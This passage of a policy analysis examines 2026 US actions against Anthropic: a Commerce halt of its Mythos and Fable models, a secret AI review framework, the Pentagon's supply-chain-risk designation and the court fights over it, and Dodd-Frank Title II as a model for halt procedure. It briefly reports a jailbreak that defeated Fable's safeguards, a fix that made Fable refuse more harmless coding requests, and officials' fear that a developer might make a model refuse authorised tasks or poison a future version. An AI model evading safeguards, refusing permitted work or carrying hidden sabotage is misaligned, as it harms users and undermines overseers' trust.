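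Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

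On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back online on 1 July. His letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the closing paragraph, in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. He did not define either condition or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, so it has a side in the dispute, but the quoted terms support its description of the letter as a ceasefire.

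Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the public has only the company's summary of CAISI's view. If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

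Anthropic promised more than a fix for one jailbreak. It offered early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government research. The company described some of this as a continuation of earlier work, and it may have wanted to do all of it anyway. But an agency that can impose a halt "until further notice" has a lot of bargaining power. Anthropic made these offers while Commerce controlled whether it could sell its best models, and shortly after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

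### Which checks operated

Lutnick's letter gave a legal ground but hardly any facts. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). He did not explain how Fable would help them. The regulation he relied on concerns a defined group of countries, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but he restricted access for all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

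The government did not publish the order. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A company that wanted to keep such a letter secret, perhaps to protect a coming share sale, could probably have blamed the outage on something else.

Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. Amodei argued his case by telephone on Friday, but he was speaking to the officials who were threatening the company, and he had no written evidence to respond to. No other department had to approve the letter.

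Negotiation took the place of an internal appeal and was about as fast. Anthropic won partial relief after fourteen days and full relief after eighteen, while an appeal against a temporary denial order takes about three weeks. But Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce without a set standard of proof, whereas a formal appeal has one and produces a written decision that other developers could learn from.

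One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who had lost access to the models their product depended on. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

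Legion had a serious argument, because a Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies across the industry rely on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

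Commerce could have replied that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this a stretch, because the bureau has said that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Legion might still have lost, because under the 2018 act its argument would have had to meet the same demanding test that Changji Esquel failed to meet.

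An inspector general could examine matters that the lawsuit never reached, such as who called the government on 11 and 12 June, what CAISI had concluded by then, and whether anyone tested competing models. An inspector's access would be particularly useful here because the public dispute depends on conversations and test results known only to the participants. Neither Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction nor Anthropic's timeline reports any involvement by an inspector general during the eighteen days, which isn't surprising so early.

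Within a week, on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it, the date of the first warning to Anthropic and the criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard. One signatory, Ted Lieu, would soon sponsor the shutdown bill, so he evidently supported such a power even though he objected to this use of it.

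The July hearing, formally about the bureau's budget, took place after the models were back online. Kessler declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Members got some answers about procedure but very little about the evidence.

The order also had no end date, unlike a temporary denial order, so it would not expire on its own. The checks that visibly had an effect during the eighteen days were therefore publicity, most of it due to Anthropic, and the company's bargaining power. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, a valuation of $965 billion and models that the government wanted. A small developer would have had far less to bargain with.

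### The review framework and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency sixty days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use.

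*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) places those thirty days before the release to trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft had allowed up to ninety days and that some industry officials had wanted fourteen. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no claim under the order itself.

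OpenAI went through something like this process before the framework existed. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

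The delay lasted about twelve days, which is short for a security review, but nobody outside the process could have predicted its length. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government had not defined when the review period started, what justified an extension or what happened when the period ended. By August, roughly a hundred organisations had early access, which gave them a head start over competitors that had to wait. No criteria for choosing them had been published.

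On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. It refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day officials met representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The details were for these companies only, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been quite final. The White House had not put any one department or official in charge.

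Officials told the companies that, for now, the review would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Testing before release matters most for these models because no government can recall them afterward. Officials could defend the exemption if every open model falls well below the NSA's threshold, but outsiders cannot check this while the threshold is secret.

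### Secrecy and the charge of licensing without law

Some secrecy is easy to defend. A published test could reveal which weaknesses in government systems worry the NSA, and attackers could use the test to pick the model most useful to them. Developers might train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any safer. Companies also need to know that officials will not leak details of unreleased products.

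These reasons apply much more to test questions and results than to the rules of the process, since an attacker would learn next to nothing from a deadline or a right of appeal. De Mooy points out that export regulations have publicly stated for decades which encryption strengths and computer speeds they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that officials publish the types of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, and statistics on how many models they reviewed and with what outcome. If a review reached the time limit, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

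Secrecy also affects competition, because the large companies at the August meeting know rules that smaller developers may one day have to follow. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for open models reduces this disadvantage for now, but it doesn't help small companies with closed models.

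Critics on the left and right call the arrangement effectively licensing. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the executive order a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the licensing argument in August. This overstates the legal position, since the order doesn't require anyone to submit a model and no published law forbids releasing one without review.

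In practice the critics are mostly right, and the best evidence is what officials have said. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the executive order's pathway, S&P Global reported. A developer who declines the voluntary review therefore risks a compulsory order under a legal theory that no court has tested.

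The Center for American Progress also worries that an administration could show favouritism by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back one company's release while approving a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the lack of published criteria would make such favouritism even harder to prove.

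In September, CBS News still described the framework as hidden (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, said on 13 October that the administration had still not released it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). His open questions included which models the framework covers and who has access to it. He also asked whether a developer in the programme may share a model with foreign governments, which matters to allies such as Britain, whose own testers lost access to Fable in June.

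## How fast courts reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Commerce lifted its June controls before any judge had ruled on them. Two courts issued full rulings in an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and they disagreed. In that dispute, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. The government had never applied the label to an American company, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*.

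### The label and the contract dispute

A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that command troops or form part of a weapon. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to committees of Congress. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the law gives him no power over other agencies' purchases. He also cannot use it to make every defense contractor stop working with the supplier.

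The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also allows the department to exclude a supplier's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked both laws against Anthropic. He used the 2018 act to exclude Claude from the department's information systems, including where contractors used it for Pentagon work.

The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing laws were written without AI surveillance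 in mind.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the government can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

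The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

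### Two lawsuits on different timetables

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It chose the federal trial court in San Francisco to challenge Trump's directive and the designation under the 2010 law. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and must be filed within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The dates below come mainly from Lin's order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

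| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | 0 |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice | 5 |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both challenges | 10 |
| 24 March | Lin holds the first hearing | 25 |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 27 |
| 2 April | The government appeals against the injunction | 34 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | 40 |
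| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument | 81 |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 181 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that a judge can grant before deciding a case. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that winning later could not repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction. Lin granted the injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued and two days after the hearing. She delayed its effect by a week, which gave the government time to ask a higher court to intervene. The government appealed but did not request an emergency stay.

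The injunction blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. The Pentagon could still replace Claude with another company's model by lawful means.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay on 11 March, and the court refused 28 days later. The judges accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought a contained financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. They expedited the case instead. From April, Anthropic was therefore protected from one designation while the other stayed in force.

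Even on that schedule, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days from filing to judgment. Two days after the argument, the judges asked both sides for more briefs. In early June, three months after the notice, the Pentagon finished reconsidering its decision and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). This internal appeal was much slower than Lin's emergency ruling. Anthropic then had the court combine a second petition with the first, and the extra briefing ran into August. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have refused that round of briefs.

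The dispute was still unresolved in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) said the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request, pending the D.C. Circuit's decision.

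### Retaliation for speech

Anthropic's main constitutional argument was that the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

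The government said the case concerned a contract term and involved no protected speech. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin disagreed, because the department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in a "hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

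In April the D.C. Circuit said Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled during the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. In September the court found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive, because officials seldom publish their reasons for disliking a company. Hegseth had announced the ban in a post accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". If Hegseth had instead sent a dry private letter, Lin would have had much less evidence of motive.

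### Lack of notice

Anthropic also argued that the government violated its right to due process by imposing the bans before the company could respond. The government answered that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin accepted that officials may act first in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money out of reach, but she found no such urgency here.

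She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have shown the sensor maker Hesai the unclassified evidence against it, and let it reply in writing, before labelling it a Chinese military company. Yet the court left the label in place while the department corrected its procedure, so a company can prove it got inadequate notice and still get no immediate relief.

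Even brief notice could have corrected a mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems. To change anything, it must supply a new model, which the department tests first. By the end of the case, the government had stopped defending the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

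### Limits of the statutes and the missing reasons

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also found the narrower designation unlawful. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage or subvert a system. She saw no reason to expect that from a supplier that had openly insisted on contract terms and offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor.

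The law's internal safeguards had not worked either. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin thought better information might have changed the decision. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious because officials had written their reasons after Hegseth announced the result and had changed them during the lawsuit.

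Lin rejected the argument that Trump's directive in itself exceeded his powers. Five agencies, including Commerce and NASA, won on one statutory claim because the record did not show that they had gone beyond interim steps, but they still lost on retaliation and due process. Only a few bodies that had taken no part in the bans, such as the Social Security Administration, won on those two claims as well.

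The D.C. Circuit majority deferred much more to the department, holding that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the May argument, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson, who later dissented, had told the government's lawyers that Hegseth had overreached.

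The majority's worry has some merit, since tests could miss a flaw a developer hid on purpose. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was officials' distrust, and if a court accepts that as enough, a supplier has little it can disprove. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defended that result in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

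The two rulings do not contradict each other outright. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the department could exclude Claude under the 2018 act, so it did not consider the ban on contractors' private dealings, the measure hardest to defend. The 2018 act also covers manipulation by any person, while the 2010 law requires that an adversary be involved. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the majority has given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also thought the ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk, as it wrote in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

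### What the judges could see

None of the evidence in the California case was secret. The government filed its whole record on the public docket, and its justification for the designation was four pages by Michael. Lin also had a contractor's background report, two later statements by Michael, the negotiating emails and sworn technical explanations from Anthropic. Anthropic did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued, but nobody attributed the delay to classified material.

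The D.C. Circuit took its account of the department's reasons largely from the same memo. The Clearinghouse's docket summary lists no classified or sealed filing, though it may be incomplete. The courts' disagreement therefore seems to stem mainly from how each read the law and how far each trusted the department, rather than from an intelligence file that only one had seen.

### Whether relief came in time

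Several agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. Over the next month, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the bans, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Anthropic's revenue still grew that spring, which the government cited as proof that the bans did little damage. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force. But the D.C. designation was also in force, so most of the damage Anthropic feared would probably have come from the government-wide ban and the boycott, both of which she had blocked.

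A final ruling came too late to be much use on its own. In early March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended around the start of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin had ruled for the company earlier, in August, but about a week later Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

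Suspending a halt order could be riskier for a court than suspending the designation. The designation restricted purchasing but left Anthropic free to run Claude and sell it to the public. Lin could suspend it at little risk because the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. A judge who suspended a halt order might restart a dangerous model, and the evidence might be classified and take weeks to examine. But a developer whose main product is offline could show irreparable harm at once, and it would probably sue on the first day instead of the tenth.

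Lin's review took 17 days, nearly as long as the June export-control order on Anthropic lasted. A developer challenging such an order could still argue retaliation and lack of notice, but not that the order was arbitrary and capricious.

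## Several approvals and a 24-hour court review: the US power to seize failing financial firms

Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, by which time the bans were already in force. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, instead provides for several approvals and a court hearing before the government acts. It lets the Treasury appoint a receiver to sell or wind down a failing financial company. If the company objects, a judge has 24 hours to rule. Anyone who wants several officials and a court to approve an AI halt order in advance would probably start from a law like this one.

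### Why regulators close banks before a hearing

A bank promises to repay its depositors on demand, but it lends most of their money out for years at a time. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and could raise only $80 million by selling its loans in a hurry. The depositors who withdraw first get all their money back, and once the $80 million is gone, the rest get nothing. Any depositor who hears that the bank might fail therefore has good reason to withdraw immediately, and enough withdrawals can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. A public hearing on whether to close the bank could set off those withdrawals.

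US regulators close an insured bank before the bank can contest the decision. They appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC insures deposits and is also a resolution authority, a body empowered to take over a failing bank and sell it, wind it down or impose losses on its investors. After the appointment, the bank has 30 days to ask a court to remove the receiver, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018).

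In 2008 this procedure did not cover the parent companies of banks, or investment firms such as Lehman Brothers. The government could leave them to ordinary bankruptcy, as it left Lehman, or rescue them with public money. Title II, also known as the Orderly Liquidation Authority, gave the government a way to seize them. The House of Representatives wanted courts to review a seizure afterwards, as they do for banks, but the Senate's version, which required a judge to approve it beforehand, became law, as the Columbia law professor Thomas Merrill explained in *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II* (2013).

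### Who has to agree

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC must both recommend the seizure in writing. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section requires the votes of "not fewer than 2/3 of the members" then serving on each board. With every seat filled, that is five of the seven Federal Reserve governors and four of the five FDIC directors. Vacancies lower the number, so an FDIC board with three members could approve a recommendation with two votes. The boards must also explain why bankruptcy would not be appropriate and how likely a private solution is.

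For brokers, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC, again by two-thirds. For insurers, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, whom the treasury secretary appoints, gives the approval instead. The secretary also makes the final decision, so two of the three approvals in an insurance case come from the Treasury.

The secretary decides "in consultation with the President" and must make seven findings. If the company fights the seizure, a judge can review only two of them.

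| The secretary must find that | Can a judge review it? |
|---|---|
| the company is in default or in danger of default | Yes |
| its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability | No |
| no viable private alternative could prevent the default | No |
| the effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability | No |
| a seizure would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its cost and the risk of encouraging recklessness | No |
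| a regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt covered by such an order | No |
| the company meets the legal definition of a financial company | Yes |

Even the first finding leaves officials some discretion. A company is in danger of default if, for example, its assets are "likely to be" worth less than its debts, and the law sets no date by which this must happen. The U.S. Treasury recommended in 2018 that officials look no more than 90 days ahead.

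### Twenty-four hours in court

The secretary first notifies the company. If its board consents, the FDIC takes over and no judge is involved. Title II makes consent easier by protecting directors from shareholder and creditor lawsuits if they agree in good faith.

If the board refuses, the secretary must file a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. According to the U.S. Code, the court hears the case "on a strictly confidential basis". The company can attend the hearing and oppose the petition, but its creditors, employees and trading partners don't know the case exists. Anyone who recklessly reveals it faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

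The judge decides only whether the two reviewable findings are arbitrary and capricious. If they are not, the judge must authorise the seizure immediately. Otherwise, the judge must give written reasons and allow the secretary "an immediate opportunity to amend and refile", so a company that wins may face a revised petition the same day.

If the judge does not rule "within 24 hours of receipt of the petition", the petition "shall be granted by operation of law" and the liquidation starts automatically.

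The company then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, and another 30 days after that court's decision to ask the Supreme Court for review. Both courts must act quickly and may consider only the same two findings. Meanwhile the ruling "shall not be subject to any stay or injunction pending appeal", so the FDIC can go on selling the business, and a company that wins its appeal might have very little left to recover. The receivership ends after three years, with up to two one-year extensions and more time if lawsuits are still running.

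Other overseers can ask broader questions, but only later. The treasury secretary must explain the decision in writing to congressional leaders and two committees within 24 hours of appointing the receiver. The FDIC must report to those committees within 60 days of the appointment, publish the report online and update it at least quarterly. It must name every claimant it treated differently from others in the same position and explain why. This would be useful against favouritism, because it gives creditors who were treated worse the comparison they need to complain.

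The Government Accountability Office must review the basis for every seizure, so its auditors can examine the five findings that the judge could not. Inspectors general at the FDIC and the Treasury must audit the liquidation, but none of these reviewers can return the company to its owners.

### The constitutional objections

Merrill told Congress in 2013 that Title II violated the right to due process. He said that in an emergency, the Constitution allows the government to take property before a hearing if it offers a fair one promptly afterwards. Title II offers no full hearing afterwards, and he considered the one it offers beforehand so short and narrow as to be "effectively meaningless". Creditors and shareholders, who stand to lose the most money, get no notice.

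He also thought the law misused the courts, because Congress wanted a judge's authority behind the seizure but gave the judge a day to decide and barred the judge from reviewing most of the decision. He argued that the disclosure penalty violated freedom of speech, because directors could go to prison for truthfully saying that the government was suing their company.

The main reply is that a longer or more public hearing would cause the panic that the law exists to prevent. Merrill accepted this. The choice of which findings a court can review also has some merit. With the regulators' records, a judge could make some progress in a day on whether a firm is a financial company and whether it owes more than it owns. But judges have no special skill at forecasting whether its bankruptcy would spread through the financial system. The Treasury needs secrecy only until the receiver takes over,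 and a day's silence is much easier to defend than the months of secrecy surrounding the White House's AI review framework.

Merrill proposed returning to the House version, in which the government seizes the company and the company can then challenge every finding in an ordinary lawsuit with no deadline for the judge. He admitted that a court would be reluctant to undo a liquidation already under way, but thought the prospect of a real trial would make officials more careful.

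The U.S. Treasury agreed with much of the criticism in 2018, writing that Title II gave officials "far too much unchecked administrative discretion". It wanted judges to review all seven findings, still under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. It offered Congress two options on timing. One was close to Merrill's. The other kept the 24-hour hearing but let the appeals court decide every issue afresh, including arguments the company had not had time to raise at the hearing. The Treasury defended the hearing on the grounds that even a rushed judge could catch a clear abuse of power, such as an attempt to seize a plainly healthy firm. Congress has adopted neither option.

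Merrill's preferred order of events suits AI better than banking. A bank is hard to reassemble once the FDIC has sold its parts, so a court that rules six months later may be able to award only money. A developer can restore a withdrawn model almost at once, as Anthropic did with Fable, so it still benefits from winning late, even if some customers have left.

A 24-hour hearing on a dangerous model would also be harder than one on a failing bank. Bank examiners have usually studied a firm's accounts for years, and insolvency has a definition. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. In a day, a judge could probably establish whether the law covered the model and whether the agency had run the tests it was relying on. Deciding whether those tests justified a halt would take expert witnesses and much more time.

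### Why no court has tested the procedure

The government has never used Title II, so the 24-hour court review is untested. Nobody knows whether a judge would accept the deadline, rule against the secretary or strike down the procedure as unconstitutional.

Eleven states challenged the power in court without waiting for a seizure. Their pension funds owned bonds issued by large financial companies, and the states said those bonds were already less valuable because Title II lets the FDIC pay some creditors more than others of the same rank. In *State Natl Bank of Big Spring v. Jacob Lew* (2015), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider whether the power was constitutional. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that the states would suffer only if the government seized a company they had invested in and then treated them worse than similar creditors. He also found that they had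 failed to show their bonds had lost any value. He added that their theory would let almost any investor challenge any bankruptcy law before a bankruptcy happened.

Kavanaugh left the states free to raise their constitutional arguments if a seizure ever harmed them, but by then the FDIC would be in control of the firm.

An AI developer might be more successful. In the same opinion, the court let State National Bank, a small Texas bank, challenge the existence of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without first breaking one of the bureau's rules, because the bureau already regulated the bank and was costing it money. A developer that had to file reports with a new AI agency could presumably challenge the agency's structure in the same way. A challenge to the halt power alone might still be premature until the agency had used it or threatened to.

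Another part of the ruling bears on regulatory capture. State National Bank complained that the government had designated a competitor, GE Capital, as important enough to need extra supervision, which the bank said made lenders trust GE Capital more. Kavanaugh rejected this as too speculative, but noted that a company can sometimes sue when an agency unlawfully lifts restrictions on its competitor. An AI developer might therefore be able to challenge a decision that freed a rival from safety rules. This would be much harder if the agency had never issued a halt order, because US courts usually decline to review decisions not to enforce the law.

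Title II did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in March 2023. The law's definition of a financial company excludes any subsidiary that is "an insured depository institution", since the FDIC already had its older power over those. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Title II does cover the bank's parent, a holding company, but officials can use it only if ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. Because the FDIC already controlled the bank, the parent's bankruptcy probably posed little danger to anyone else. The parent filed for bankruptcy a week after the bank closed.

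Officials did make one emergency decision that weekend, to protect deposits above the insurance limit, and announced it on Sunday evening. The older banking law required almost the same approvals as Title II: two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the FDIC's, and the treasury secretary after consulting the president. A bill that later reached the U.S. House of Representatives would have made officials notify two congressional committees before such a decision and document the data behind it.

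So three institutions can agree within a weekend when they have to. This case was easier than a contested seizure, though, because depositors had no reason to object to getting their money back.

### How much protection several approvals give

Suppose three officials each decide whether to approve a halt order. Each has a 0.1 probability of approving an unjustified order and a 0.2 probability of refusing a justified one. If they make these mistakes independently, the chance of a wrong decision depends on how many approvals the law requires.

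| Approvals required | Unjustified order passes | Justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.271 | 0.008 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.488 |

If one approval is required, an unjustified order fails only if all three officials refuse it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If all three must approve, it passes with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. But requiring all three also makes justified orders more likely to fail, because the probability that at least one official blocks a needed halt is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488.

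One official acting alone would wrongly approve a halt with probability 0.1 and wrongly refuse one with probability 0.2. Requiring all three approvals almost eliminates wrongful halts but blocks nearly half of the needed ones. A two-of-three rule makes both errors less likely than they are with one official.

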